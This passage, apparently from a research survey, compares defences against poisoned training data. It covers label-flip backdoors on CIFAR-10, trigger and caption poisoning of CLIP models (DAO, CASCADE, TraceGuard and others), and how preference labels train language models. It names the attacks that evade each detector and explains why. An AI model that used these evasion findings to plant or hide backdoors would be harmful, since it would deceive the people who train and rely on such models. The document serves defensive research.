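| dog→cat, SPECTRE | 10,000 | 89.1% | 51.3% |
| dog→cat, class-centre margin | 2,728 | 91.9% | 24.3% |

On truck→deer, SPECTRE and the label check both almost eliminate the backdoor, and the label check's main advantage is 1.3 points more clean accuracy. On dog→cat, the attack succeeds less than half as often after the label check as after SPECTRE. Even after the label check, its success rate is far above the 6.1% that remains with correct labels, so neither defence fully removes the attack.

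### Why the detectors delete so many clean images

Dey and Islam also counted how many correctly labelled images each method must delete to catch 90% of the flips. The detectors delete the same share of every class.

| Method | truck→deer | dog→cat |
|---|---|---|
| SPECTRE | 8,555 | catches only 84.9% after deleting half the data |
| Activation clustering | 8,630 | 23,617 |
| Spectral signatures | 11,145 | catches only 76.4% after deleting half the data |
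| Trimmed class-centre margin | 69 | 2,082 |

The figure for SPECTRE on truck→deer is slightly too high. Deleting 20% of each class caught about 96% of the flips, so deleting less might have been enough to catch 90%. This doesn't change the overall result, because the label check loses only 69 clean images.

Most of the clean images that the detectors delete come from classes with little or no poison. On truck→deer, SPECTRE deleted 10,000 images, but only about 1,200 of them had the label "deer". At most 291 flips had other labels, so at least 8,400 of the 8,555 clean images it deleted must have come from the other nine classes.

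A defender can't avoid this by ranking all the images together, because scores aren't comparable between classes. When Dey and Islam deleted the 2,728 images with the highest SPECTRE scores on dog→cat, 2,372 of them weren't labelled "cat", and the deletion removed only 23.3% of the flipped images. Deleting the same number from the "cat" class alone removed 80.5%.

If the defender knows the target class, SPECTRE becomes competitive with the class-centre margin. On dog→cat, SPECTRE then caught 82.8% of the flips and deleted 1,739 clean images, while the margin caught 90.0% and deleted 2,082. Dey and Islam say that no defender would know the target class, but SPECTRE has its own method for identifying it. That method worked when Hayase and colleagues tested it on altered images, but Dey and Islam don't report how well it works on FLIP's labels. If it works there, their comparison overstates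 how many clean images SPECTRE would delete on dog→cat, where all but one of the 1,500 flips have the label "cat".

Knowing the class would help less on truck→deer, because only 80.6% of the flips have the label "deer". The class-centre margin doesn't have this limit because it can compare scores across all classes.

### Why frozen features don't help these detectors

Frozen features greatly improve label checks, but they can make the subgroup detectors worse. When Dey and Islam ran activation clustering on the examples labelled "cat" in the dog→cat case, its AUROC was 0.903 with the poisoned model's features and 0.122 with frozen DINOv2 features.

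On DINOv2's features, activation clustering ranked most flipped dogs as less suspicious than most real cats. k-means divided the class almost evenly, into 47.7% and 52.3%. Reversing the ranking would have given an AUROC of 0.878, so the split may have partly separated dogs from cats. But the method treats the smaller group as the poison, which is little better than chance when the two groups are nearly equal in size.

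Dey and Islam suggest that the group these detectors find forms because the poisoned model has learned the trigger. A frozen encoder has not learned the trigger, so the largest differences in its representations of the class may be unrelated to the attack.

This also helps explain why activation clustering scored 0.903 on features where neighbour disagreement scored only 0.546. Training moves the flipped dogs in among the examples labelled "cat", but they can still form a distinct group there, which clustering can find. A defender should therefore use frozen features for label checks and the trained model's features for subgroup detectors.

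### Altered images that the detectors miss

Subtle triggers can defeat clustering even when the attacker alters the images. *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021) gives the example of a one-pixel trigger on CIFAR-10, which leaves poisoned and clean images poorly separated in the model's features. Activation clustering also performed poorly in Hayase and colleagues' one-pixel tests.

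A high silhouette score can also be a false alarm. *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) studies triggers that work on models nobody has poisoned. The scores for sets of clean images overlapped with those for sets that also contained triggered images, and many clean sets had some of the highest scores. Because the training data wasn't poisoned, this test is better evidence about false alarms than about how many attacks the method misses.

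SPECTRE has failed too. *Backdoor Attacks Against Dataset Distillation* (2023) tests it against DOORPING, an attack that puts a backdoor in the synthetic images that dataset distillation creates when it compresses a large training set into a small one. SPECTRE separated the poisoned images well on SVHN, a dataset of house numbers. On STL10, a dataset of everyday objects, its accuracy was never above 50%, even though the researchers had limited the search to the target class.

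There is less evidence about triggers designed to be hard to see. Hayase and colleagues leave hidden-trigger attacks, in which the poisoned training images don't visibly contain the trigger, to future research. Other attacks spread the trigger over the whole image by changing the image's frequencies. The faint waves in Hayase and colleagues' tests, a simple pattern of this kind, evaded both older detectors but not SPECTRE. That result doesn't show that SPECTRE would stop frequency-based attacks designed to avoid detection.

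### Testing what a cluster does to the model

CCA-UD, the method in *Universal Detection of Backdoor Attacks via Density-based Clustering and Centroids Analysis*, addresses two weaknesses of activation clustering. It replaces k-means with DBSCAN, then tests each cluster by its effect on the model instead of by its size:

1. Average the features of the examples in the cluster.
2. Subtract the average features of a few trusted examples from the same class. The difference should mostly describe the trigger, if there is one.
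3. Add that difference to the features of trusted examples from other classes.
4. Flag the cluster if the model now assigns a large share of those examples to the cluster's class.

Suppose each image has two features. Trusted deer average (2, 1), and a suspicious cluster labelled "deer" averages (2, 6), so the difference is (0, 5). Adding this difference to a trusted frog at (7, 1) moves it to (7, 6). If the model now classifies the frog as a deer, and does the same for most cars and ships shifted by the same amount, the cluster probably contains a trigger. The difference for a harmless group, such as deer in snow, should not change the classifications this way.

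The CCA-UD paper reports tests on five kinds of image, including digits, traffic signs and faces. The attacks used local patches or patterns over the whole image, and some kept the correct labels while others used incorrect ones. The paper reports that CCA-UD was very effective in every case and always did better than the existing methods in the comparison. But unlike activation clustering, CCA-UD needs a trusted set.

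These tests didn't include label-only poison, and CCA-UD might not find it. Trucks labelled "deer" contain no trigger, so the difference between their average and that of real deer may mostly describe trucks. Adding that difference to a frog might not make the model classify it as "deer". An older detector by Xiang and colleagues has a similar limitation. It blurs the images in each cluster and checks whether the model's predictions change, so it needs a trigger that blurring can remove.

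### Combining two detectors for medical images

*Fusing Spectral Signatures and Activation Clustering for Backdoor Detection* (Tamang, 2026) averages two scores for each image. The first is the image's rank within its class under spectral signatures, from 0 to 1. The second is 1 if activation clustering flags the image and 0 otherwise. Activation clustering splits each class into two clusters and flags the smaller one only if it makes up at most 35% of the class. An image at the 80th percentile would score 0.9 if it is in a flagged cluster and 0.4 if it isn't.

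Tamang tested the method on small chest X-rays and on CIFAR-10, stamping a white square on some images and giving them the wrong label. Each result is the average of five training runs. The last three columns give the AUROC of spectral signatures, the recall of activation clustering and the AUROC of the combined score.

| Data | Poison in the whole dataset | Spectral signatures | Activation clustering | Combined |
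|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | 1% | 0.986 | 99.6% | 1.000 |
| Chest X-rays | 5% | 0.940 | 99.8% | 0.999 |
| Chest X-rays | 10% | 0.894 | 99.5% | 0.996 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1% | 0.934 | 91.6% | 0.968 |
| CIFAR-10 | 5% | 0.811 | 96.0% | 0.963 |
| CIFAR-10 | 10% | 0.545 | 0.0% | 0.545 |

The combined score beat spectral signatures on the X-rays, but Tamang doesn't show that it beat activation clustering, which already found almost all the poisoned images. In the one run Tamang describes in detail, a stricter rule that flagged an image only when both detectors did found 61.7% of the poisoned images, while activation clustering alone found all of them. Neither had any false alarms.

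In the last row, both detectors failed although the backdoor worked 97.2% of the time. Activation clustering flagged no images, and Tamang offers a likely reason. CIFAR-10's target class starts with 5,000 images, and poisoning 10% of the whole dataset adds another 5,000, so half of the class is poisoned. If k-means separated the two halves, neither would be small enough to meet the 35% limit. On the X-rays, the same 10% made up only 28% of the target class, so a cluster of the poisoned images could meet the limit.

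Tamang does not explain why spectral signatures fail, but the scoring method may be the reason. The algorithm scores examples by their squared distance from the class average. Poisoned examples lie (1 − e) × D from that average, and clean ones lie e × D from it. When half the class is poisoned (e = 0.5), the two distances are equal, so the scores can't separate the groups even if the algorithm has found exactly the right direction. The other CIFAR-10 results fit this explanation. As the poisoned share of the target class rises from 9% to 33% to 50%, AUROC falls from 0.934 to 0.811 to 0.545.

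The two detectors also raised false alarms on clean data. Activation clustering flagged 1,731 and 1,499 of the 50,000 images in two of the five runs on unpoisoned CIFAR-10, and none in the other three. Tamang found no cause for the difference. A hospital that trained its model only once could not use the number of flagged images to tell such a false alarm from a real attack.

### Results by type of poison

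The class-centre margin might also catch altered images with wrong labels, because a truck with a small mark on it still looks like a truck. But Dey and Islam tested it only on label-only backdoors. In the table below, "untested" means none of the studies compared here reports a result for that combination.

| Type of poison | Spectral signatures | Activation clustering | SPECTRE | CCA-UD | Class-centre margin, frozen features |
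|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flipped labels without a backdoor | untested | untested | untested | untested | untested |
| Label-only backdoor, truck→deer | mostly fails | mostly fails | works, but deletes 20% of the data | untested | works, and deletes 6% |
| Label-only backdoor, dog→cat | catches 76% of flips after deleting half the data | catches 90% after deleting half the data | leaves 51% attack success | untested | leaves 24% attack success |
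| Small mark on the image, wrong label | works in some tests | works in some tests | works | works | untested |
| Faint waves over the image, wrong label | fails | fails | works | works | untested |
| Altered image, correct label | often fails | mostly fails | works | works | untested |
| White square on chest X-rays, wrong label | works fairly well | works | untested | untested | untested |

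## Checking captions against images

A neighbour vote counts matching labels, so it doesn't work on captions. Ten photographs of the same truck can have ten different captions that are all correct, so a caption isn't suspicious just because it differs from its neighbours' captions. Class centres and Confident Learning don't work either, because captions have no fixed classes. The defender instead has to measure how close two captions are in meaning and how well a caption fits its image.

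### Measuring the match with CLIP

CLIP, the encoder trained on pictures and their captions, can provide both measurements. It has one network for pictures and one for text, and both produce lists of numbers in the same feature space. During training, CLIP receives a batch of pairs and learns to match each picture with its own caption. For each picture, training raises this probability:

probability = exp(similarity to its own caption ÷ T) ÷ (sum of exp(similarity ÷ T) over all captions in the batch)

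Similarity here is cosine similarity, and T is a number that CLIP also learns. Suppose a picture of a truck has similarities of 0.30, 0.20 and 0.15 to the three captions in a batch, and T is 0.05. If the first caption belongs to the picture, the probability is 403 ÷ (403 + 55 + 20), or 84%. CLIP also learns to match each caption with its picture in the same way.

CLIP similarity filtering, the simplest caption check, uses a frozen copy of CLIP to compute the similarity between each image and its caption, then deletes the pairs with the lowest similarity. It takes one pass through the data and was used to build LAION-400M, a public dataset of 400 million image-caption pairs.

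CLIP similarity is computed for each image-caption pair separately. A genuine caption such as "our best day yet" may therefore get a low score, and a false caption may score fairly high if it describes something similar to the image. Comparing each pair with the rest of the dataset can help with both problems.

### Adding the neighbours

*LEMoN* adds two neighbour checks to CLIP similarity. Distances are 1 minus the cosine similarity, and a high score is suspicious:

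score = distance between image and caption + β × image-neighbour term + γ × caption-neighbour term

For the image-neighbour term, the method finds the k most similar images and averages the distances between their captions and the caption under test. For the caption-neighbour term, it finds the k most similar captions and averages the distances between their images and the image under test. Both averages give each neighbour a weight:

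weight = exp(−0.1 × distance to the neighbour) × exp(−5 × distance between the neighbour's own image and caption)

The second factor reduces the influence of neighbours whose own captions are probably wrong. The values 0.1 and 5, along with k = 30 and β = γ = 5, are defaults for when no verified captions are available.

The paper's example is a photograph of a train with the caption "This is a plane from the front view". The distances below are invented, and k is 2 to keep the arithmetic short. The two most similar images also show trains. One has a correct caption, which is 0.5 from the plane caption. The other has a false caption about a plane, which is 0.1 away but gets about 60% of the first neighbour's weight because it fits its own image poorly. The two captions most similar to the plane caption belong to photographs of planes, which are 0.6 from the train photograph.

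| Part of the score | False caption about a plane | Correct caption about a train |
|---|---|---|
| Distance between image and caption | 0.80 | 0.70 |
| 5 × image-neighbour term | 0.04 | 0.03 |
| 5 × caption-neighbour term | 0.09 | 0.03 |
| Total | 0.93 | 0.76 |

CLIP similarity alone separates the two captions by 0.10, and adding the neighbours widens the gap to 0.17. Setting β and γ to zero reduces the method to CLIP similarity. Deep k-NN is another special case that uses only the image neighbours and checks whether their labels match the image's own.

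*LEMoN* also contains a proof that an unweighted neighbour term can beat chance. Its average for wrong pairs exceeds its average for correct ones by:

gap = share of neighbours with the same meaning × share of neighbours with correct pairs × extra distance between unrelated items

Suppose half of a caption's neighbours share its meaning, and unrelated images lie 0.2 further apart than related ones. If 40% of the neighbouring pairs are wrong, the gap is 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.2, or 0.06. If 90% are wrong, it is only 0.01. The proof assumes that the share of wrong pairs is the same throughout the dataset. This suits random mistakes, but not an attacker who repeats one false caption hundreds of times, because each copy is then surrounded by other false captions.

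### Results on accidental errors

The LEMoN experiments created errors by giving 40% of the examples a caption from another example. Some replacements were random, while others came from the same category or shared a noun with the original caption. To run Deep k-NN on captions, the researchers used k-means to sort them into 100 clusters and treated each cluster as a class. The table gives AUROC.

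| Method | Flickr30k photographs | MSCOCO photographs | Film posters and plots | Chest X-rays and reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep k-NN on 100 caption clusters | 0.711 | 0.766 | 0.612 | 0.629 |
| CLIP similarity | 0.948 | 0.938 | 0.851 | 0.641 |
| LEMoN, default settings | 0.936 | 0.920 | 0.843 | 0.663 |
| LEMoN, tuned on verified captions | 0.945 | 0.956 | 0.860 | 0.704 |

Deep k-NN had an AUROC of 0.978 on CIFAR-10's ordinary class labels in the same study, so clustering the captions probably loses most of the information. Clustering can put a false caption in the same cluster as the true one, or put two correct captions for similar pictures in different clusters.

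With its default settings, LEMoN did worse than plain CLIP similarity on three of the four datasets. Its advantage on photographs and film posters depended on tuning with verified captions. In separate tests of each part of the score, the distance between image and caption mattered most. Image neighbours usually helped more than caption neighbours, but caption neighbours helped more for film posters.

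LEMoN also appeared to find naturally occurring errors better than CLIP similarity did. The researchers inspected the 200 most suspicious examples in each dataset without knowing which method had selected them. On Flickr30k, 41.0% of the captions LEMoN selected were wrong, compared with 32.5% for CLIP similarity. On MSCOCO, the figures were 25.5% and 19.5%. Each figure was uncertain by about six or seven percentage points either way, and most of the captions flagged by both methods were correct. *LEMoN* warns that such false alarms may fall mainly on rare concepts, dialect phrases and under-represented languages, and recommends that experts review flagged examples before anyone deletes them.

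### Training the encoder on noisy X-ray reports

General encoders do poorly on chest X-rays. The results in the last column of the table are low even though they used BiomedCLIP, an encoder trained on 15 million biomedical pairs. Training a new CLIP on the X-ray dataset itself, with 40% of its reports still wrong, raised the score for CLIP similarity from 0.641 to 0.765 and for LEMoN with default settings from 0.663 to 0.770. Both methods reached 0.884 with CheXzero, an encoder trained on the correct X-ray reports, but a defender with a corrupted dataset wouldn't have those reports.

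The X-ray result seems to contradict the earlier finding that training features on suspect labels makes the false ones harder to detect. The results probably differ because the false X-ray reports are inconsistent with one another. Random swaps pair an X-ray of a broken rib with many different reports, so the model has no consistent false rule to learn, while the correct reports repeatedly reinforce the same facts. An attacker's captions are consistent because the attack works only if the model learns a pattern from them. The X-ray result therefore supports training on noisy data when the errors are accidental, but provides little evidence about poisoned data.

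### Searching for sparse neighbourhoods

In a typical attack on CLIP, the attacker stamps a trigger on some pictures and gives them captions about a chosen target, such as bananas. Huang, Erfani and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Backdoor Samples in Contrastive Language Image Pretraining*, cite earlier work in which poisoning 0.01% of the pairs was enough for almost perfect attack success. They found that the poisoned pictures end up far from the clean ones in the trained model's features, and used this to detect them:

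1. Train CLIP on the suspect pairs.
2. Draw a random batch of 2,048 pairs and compute their features.
3. For each picture, measure the distance to its 16th-nearest neighbour, counting both pictures and captions as neighbours.
4. Divide that distance by the corresponding distance for each of the 16 neighbours, and average the results.

A high average means that the picture's surroundings are sparser than those of its neighbours. Suppose a poisoned picture is at a distance of 12 from its 16th-nearest neighbour, while each of its neighbours is at a distance of 4 from its own 16th-nearest neighbour. The poisoned picture's score is 3, compared with about 1 for a typical clean picture. A refined version, DAO, raises each ratio to the power of the local dimension, which describes how quickly the number of neighbours grows with distance. If doubling the distance quadruples the number of neighbours,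 the dimension is 2 and the ratio of 3 becomes 9.

Random batches are important because they separate the poisoned pairs from one another. Huang and colleagues used 2.3 million pairs from CC3M, a collection of captioned web pictures, so a poison rate of 0.01% means about 230 poisoned pairs. In the full dataset, these could form a dense group of nearest neighbours. A random batch of 2,048 pairs contains only 0.2 poisoned pairs on average, so a poisoned picture's nearest neighbours in the batch are usually clean and far away.

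With a ResNet-50 image encoder, DAO had an AUROC of at least 0.97 against all ten attacks, at poison rates from 0.01% to 0.1%. With a vision transformer, its AUROC ranged from 0.71 to 0.98. It was lowest against an attack that stamped the trigger only on pictures whose captions already mentioned the target, so the captions stayed correct. Huang and colleagues suggest filtering the data with the ResNet-50 even if the final model will have a different design.

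They also deleted the most suspicious 10% of the pairs and retrained the ResNet-50 model. Before filtering, attack success ranged from 67% to 100%. Afterwards it was below 1% for seven of nine attacks, 9.6% for a trigger made with a photo filter, and 15.0% for a combination of several triggers and targets. Clean accuracy changed by at most one point. Scoring CC3M took 15 minutes on four graphics processors, but training the first CLIP took roughly 100 processor-hours.

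### An accidental backdoor in CC3M

Huang and colleagues also ran DAO on CC3M without adding any poison and looked at the highest-scoring pairs. Some contained placeholders for images that were no longer available. Others contained similar pictures of a birthday cake with number-shaped candles, all with the same caption. The cake pictures appeared in 798 pairs, about 0.03% of the dataset, which is more than an attacker would need.

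The researchers tested whether models had learned the cake as a trigger by searching for a small pattern that would make a model give the cake's caption to other pictures. They found cake-like patterns for their own model and for a public model trained on CC12M, a larger dataset. When they added the patterns to ordinary photographs, their own model gave the cake's caption 92.4% of the time and the public model did so 98.9% of the time.

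These rates alone don't prove that the repeated pictures caused the weakness, because researchers can also find patterns that fool unpoisoned models. The resemblance to the cakes makes this explanation more likely, and retraining without the 798 pictures would test it directly. Either way, a defender can't tell from a high score whether anyone intended harm.

### Asking a model about the picture

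VDC (Versatile Data Cleanser) checks whether an image and its text agree by asking a vision-language model questions about the image. If the model answers that the vehicle in a photograph is a train but the caption says it is a plane, VDC flags the pair. The defender can read the model's answer to see why the pair was flagged, which a distance between lists of numbers doesn't show.

The LEMoN paper adapts VDC to captions using open-source models and reports AUROCs of 0.929 on Flickr30k, 0.941 on MSCOCO and 0.805 on film posters. VDC performed about as well as CLIP similarity on the photographs and worse on the posters. On chest X-rays it scored 0.508, about as good as guessing, probably because the general-purpose models couldn't interpret the scans.

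Newer models may answer such questions better, but many attacks on image-and-text models use captions that accurately describe their images. This check would miss those pairs even if the model answered every question correctly.

### CASCADE and its statistical guarantee

*When Modalities Fail to Tango* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents CASCADE, which looks for false captions that resemble one another. It first finds a few image-caption pairs that are almost certainly poisoned, then compares the doubtful captions with the captions in those pairs.

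In the first stage, part of a captioning model converts each picture's features into the features of a suitable caption. CASCADE then compares two similarities:

mismatch = |similarity of the picture to the generated caption − similarity of the picture to its given caption|

Suppose a photograph of a deer has a similarity of 0.32 to its generated caption. If its real caption has a similarity of 0.29, the mismatch is 0.03. If an attacker has replaced the real caption with one about a cat, which has a similarity of 0.12, the mismatch is 0.20. The mismatch compares each caption with a generated caption for the same picture, so a picture that fits all captions poorly doesn't automatically look suspicious.

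CASCADE fits three bell curves to the mismatches. It accepts a pair as clean if the pair has a probability above 0.8 of belonging to the curve with the lowest mismatches. The 100 pairs with the largest mismatches become the poisoned reference set, and the remaining pairs go to the second stage.

The second stage uses only the text. It measures how far each doubtful caption lies, on average, from the 100 reference captions. It also measures how far each reference caption lies from the other 99, then calculates:

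p = (1 + number of reference captions at least as far away as this one) ÷ 101

A caption about a mountain might lie 0.6 away when no reference caption lies further than 0.3. Its p is 1/101, or about 0.01. A caption about a cat might lie 0.2 away, with 60 reference captions at least as far away, so its p is 61/101, or 0.60. If the defender sets the cut-off at 0.05, CASCADE keeps the mountain pair and flags the cat pair.

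With that cut-off, a doubtful poisoned caption has at most a 5% chance of passing the second stage. This guarantee assumes exchangeability, which means that the poisoned caption and the reference captions are like random draws from the same source. The poisoned caption is then equally likely to take any of the 101 places in the ranking, and only five of those places would let it through.

The reference pairs aren't random draws, because CASCADE picks the 100 with the largest mismatches. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this but argue that treating them as random is a reasonable approximation, because nearly all of the reference pairs in their tests were poisoned. That argument is less convincing if two attackers use different targets and most of the references come from one of them. The guarantee also excludes poison that the first stage accepted as clean, and it places no limit on false alarms.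 Even if the dataset contains no poison, the first stage still selects 100 supposedly poisoned references.

The tests used CC3M with 0.5% of the pairs poisoned. The table gives the average false positive rate over nine attacks when each method flags every poisoned pair.

| Method | False positive rate at full recall | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP similarity | 45.84% | 0.961 |
| DAO | 7.85% | 0.929 |
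| CASCADE | 5.79% | 0.987 |

Full recall is a demanding standard, since one well-hidden poisoned pair can force the defender to delete many clean ones. In a dataset of 3.3 million pairs with 0.5% poison, a defender with a false positive rate of 5.79% would delete about 190,000 clean pairs to remove 16,500 poisoned ones. CASCADE did worst against BadCLIP, which optimises its trigger to suit the target caption. Its false positive rate against that attack was 15.44%, compared with 8.68% for DAO.

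At least some of the DAO figures must be wrong. For a simple patch trigger, Chen and colleagues report a false positive rate of 2.06% at full recall and an AUROC of 0.953. That false positive rate means every poisoned pair ranks above 97.94% of the clean ones, so the AUROC can't be lower than 0.979. The figures for a blended trigger conflict in the same way. This makes CASCADE's small average lead over DAO uncertain, but its lead over CLIP similarity is too large for the errors to matter.

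Training on the pairs that CASCADE kept reduced average attack success from 80.37% to 0.12%. Clean accuracy was 58.2%, compared with 59.7% for a model trained on clean data. Training on only the pairs that the first stage accepted gave 30.2% clean accuracy and 14.0% attack success, so the second stage recovers useful data and catches more poison. When the attacker optimised the trigger to fit the target captions and varied the wording, the false positive rate at full recall rose to 11.4%.

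### TraceGuard's six features

CASCADE still relies on some captions fitting their pictures badly. *TraceGuard* instead starts from the idea that a small set of poisoned examples must push the model in the same direction during training, or their effects would cancel out and the attack would fail. The poisoned examples should therefore have something in common, even if each picture fits its caption.

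TraceGuard looks for such patterns with frozen CLIP encoders and ten neighbours per example. It computes six features:

| Feature | What it measures | Suspicious value |
|---|---|---|
| Image-to-text support | How similar the caption is to the captions of the nearest images | Low |
| Text-to-image support | How similar the image is to the images of the nearest captions | Low |
| Order mismatch | How much the destination changes when steps to image and caption neighbours change order | High |
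| Support gap | How much closer the neighbours are in one form, image or text, than in the other | High |
| Phrase frequency | How common the caption's most frequent phrase is in the dataset | High |
| Erasure gain | How much image-to-text support rises when one phrase is removed | High |

The paper calls order mismatch "Neighbor Disagreement", but it is a different measure from the neighbour disagreement used for class labels. Suppose a picture of a dog has a caption about bananas. Moving to similar images and then to similar captions leads to other dogs, while the reverse order leads to bananas. For a correctly captioned dog, both orders lead to dogs.

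Erasure gain can locate the phrase responsible for a caption's low similarity to the captions of similar pictures. Suppose the caption "a dog on a beach with a red lantern" has an average similarity of 0.55 to those captions. If removing "with a red lantern" raises this to 0.70, the gain is 0.15. One such caption may describe an unusual photograph, but the phrase is worth investigating if it appears in hundreds of otherwise ordinary captions.

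These features may not expose an attack, despite the argument from training. Clean captions also repeat phrases, and a frozen encoder may not capture what the poisoned examples have in common.

### Combining the rankings

The six features have different scales, so TraceGuard ranks the examples by each one. It then builds five rankings from different combinations of the features and counts how many of them place each example in the top 10%. Averaging all six ranks could hide a strong signal from one feature behind weak signals from the others.

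It then chooses a ranking whose top examples also do well in the others, and decides how much of it to treat as suspicious. For each possible share of the dataset, it calculates:

value = share × (average count inside the share − average count outside it − 2)

Suppose the top 5% of examples have an average count of 4.2, and the rest average 0.3. The value is 0.05 × 1.9, or 0.095. Widening the share to 10% might lower the top group's average to 3.0 and the average of the rest to 0.2, for a value of 0.08, so TraceGuard would choose 5%. The defender doesn't have to know the poison rate, but the method considers only certain shares, from 1% to 70%.

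This first selection can be badly wrong, so the method refines it. It looks for a phrase that is common among the suspects but rare in the whole dataset, then selects every example containing that phrase. It also looks for a small group with the highest feature values, separated from the rest by a sharp drop. Finally, it deletes the selection whose examples differ most in average count from those outside it. On the MP-Nav attack, refinement raised recall from 5.0% to 100% and reduced the false positive rate from 20.1% to 4.4%.

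### Attacks that CLIP similarity misses

*TraceGuard* reports tests on 19 attack configurations, including attacks on CLIP training, on chatbots that describe pictures, and on image encoders. The table gives recall for seven of them and the averages for all 19. "Local density" is the method by Huang and colleagues.

| Attack | CLIP similarity | VDC | Local density | TraceGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
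| Patch Backdoor | 97.4% | 98.4% | 4.8% | 100% |
| Targeted Poisoning | 100% | 32.0% | 0% | 100% |
| BadCLIP | 97.7% | 94.9% | 13.2% | 99.2% |
| C² Attack | 1.1% | 18.3% | 4.4% | 99.6% |
| Text-Guided Backdoor | 9.1% | 74.7% | 4.0% | 100% |
| Shadowcast | 0% | 14.0% | 50.0% | 100% |
| MP-Nav | 0% | 0% | 10.0% | 100% |
| Average recall, all 19 | 36.5% | 46.9% | 7.4% | 98.4% |
| Average false positive rate, all 19 | 4.6% | 23.0% | 3.8% | 5.4% |

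CLIP similarity found more than 90% of the poison in six configurations and at most 26.3% in the other 13. It works against attacks such as Patch Backdoor, which attach a caption about the target to a picture of something else, but fails when the attacker keeps each pair plausible. Text-Guided Backdoor uses an ordinary word as its trigger and changes the pictures only slightly. Concept-Guided Backdoor uses something already visible in natural photographs as its trigger, and CLIP similarity found 7.9% of its poison.

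Shadowcast's poisoned pairs match somewhat less well than typical clean pairs, but few are among the worst matches in the dataset. A filter that deletes the worst 5% therefore removes clean pairs whose captions fit badly and leaves most of the poison. No single feature worked on both Shadowcast and Text-Guided Backdoor. Order mismatch alone found 90% of Shadowcast's poison with 5% false positives, while phrase frequency alone found all the poison from Text-Guided Backdoor.

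The evidence on BadCLIP is contradictory. In the main comparison, CLIP similarity found 97.7% of the poisoned examples with 3.6% false positives. In a separate experiment in the same paper, it found only 2% with 5% false positives. BadCLIP is therefore not good evidence that CLIP similarity works or that it fails.

TraceGuard's high recall usually stopped the attacks. Models trained on the remaining data had an attack success rate of at most 1% in 13 of the 19 configurations. CorruptEncoder, one of the other six, succeeded only 0.02% of the time without a defence and 1.66% after filtering, so its result isn't evidence for or against the filter.

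Deleting the same number of examples at random did not help. The BadCLIP++ attack still succeeded 88.8% of the time, compared with 4.2% with TraceGuard.

High recall didn't always stop an attack. TraceGuard found 91.3% of the poison from ToxicTextCLIP, an attack that works through the captions, yet attack success rose from 93.1% to 94.0%. In a separate run, deleting all the poison reduced attack success to 1.6%, so the few examples the filter missed were enough to sustain the attack.

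The results for BadCLIP++ also leave it unclear how well TraceGuard works at low poison rates. In the main test, it found all the poisoned pairs, which apparently made up about 0.3% of the dataset. When the researchers built new datasets with various poison rates, it found none of the poison at the four rates they tried between zero and 5%, while deleting 10% of each dataset. The paper doesn't explain this difference. TraceGuard also deletes data when there is no poison, and some attackers who know the method can evade it.

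### Why two tests of local density disagree

Huang and colleagues report nearly perfect detection with a ResNet-50, but their method had an average recall of 7.4% in the TraceGuard tests. The studies' different measures can't explain the gap. In the TraceGuard test on Patch Backdoor, the method flagged 4.8% of the poisoned pairs and 4.95% of the clean pairs, no better than random selection. Such a ranking could not produce the AUROC of 0.999 that Huang and colleagues report for a patch trigger.

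| | Huang and colleagues | Chen and colleagues | *TraceGuard* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data | 2.3 million CC3M pairs | CC3M | Several datasets, including 100,000 CC3M pairs |
| Poison rate | 0.01% to 0.1% | 0.5% | Varies, about 0.3% for BadCLIP++ and 5% for Text-Guided Backdoor |
| Poisoned pairs expected in a batch of 2,048 | 0.2 to 2 | 10 | 6 and 102 for those two attacks |
| Attacks | Triggers and targeted poisoning against CLIP | Nine attacks on CLIP | 19 configurations, 11 of them outside CLIP training and image retrieval |
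| Result for local density | AUROC of 0.97 or more with ResNet-50 | 7.85% false positives at full recall | 7.4% recall with 3.8% false positives |

The choice of attacks explains part of the difference. Huang and colleagues designed their method for CLIP training, and many of the TraceGuard tests involve other kinds of model. But the method also failed on Patch Backdoor and Targeted Poisoning, which are similar to attacks that it detected well in the original study.

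Higher poison rates could explain some of the other failures. With 102 poisoned pairs in a batch, all 16 nearest neighbours of a poisoned picture could also be poisoned, in which case its surroundings would no longer look sparse. With only six or ten poisoned pairs, some of the 16 must be clean. Huang and colleagues also report that the method works at rates of up to 10%, and it did well at 0.5% in the CASCADE tests, though some figures there are doubtful.

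The encoder is the most likely cause of the failure on simple triggers. Huang and colleagues search the features of a CLIP model that has trained on the poison and learned the trigger. TraceGuard's defender filters the data before training any model, and the paper doesn't state which encoder it used for local density. If it was a frozen encoder that had never learned the trigger, the method probably failed for the same reason as activation clustering on DINOv2 features. Running local density on the same 100,000 pairs with both kinds of encoder would show whether the encoder is the cause. Until then, a defender using the method should follow the original procedure and train CLIP on the suspect data first.

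### Audio, video and sensor data

All the caption tests described here pair still images with text, and chest X-rays are their closest example to sensor data. LEMoN's formula requires only a distance within each kind of data and a distance between the two, so a defender could apply it to sound clips and transcripts with an encoder trained on both. TraceGuard's neighbour features could also compare camera pictures with radar readings, although its phrase features require text. Neither study tests these uses. Video is harder to check because a caption may be true of only a few seconds of a long clip, and averaging features over the whole clip could make a correct caption look false.

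## Checking preference labels used to train language models

A preference label only records which of two responses to a prompt a rater liked better, so a defender can't test whether it is true as they could with a caption that describes a picture. Datasets often contain tens or hundreds of thousands of these labels.

### How models learn from preferences

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the developer first trains a reward model, which gives each response a score, then trains the language model to produce responses with high scores. The reward model learns through the Bradley–Terry formula, which converts two scores into a probability:

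probability that a rater prefers A = exp(score of A) ÷ (exp(score of A) + exp(score of B))

If response A scores 2 and response B scores 1, the predicted probability that a rater chooses A is 73%. Training adjusts the scores to make the raters' choices as likely as possible. The loss for a pair is the negative natural logarithm of the probability of the rater's choice, so here it is 0.31 if the rater chose A and 1.31 if the rater chose B.

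Direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses the same formula without a separate reward model. A response's score is a constant, β, times the logarithm of the factor by which training has changed the response's probability. If β is 1 and training has doubled the probability of A and halved that of B, the scores are 0.69 and −0.69, and the formula gives A an 80% chance of being preferred.

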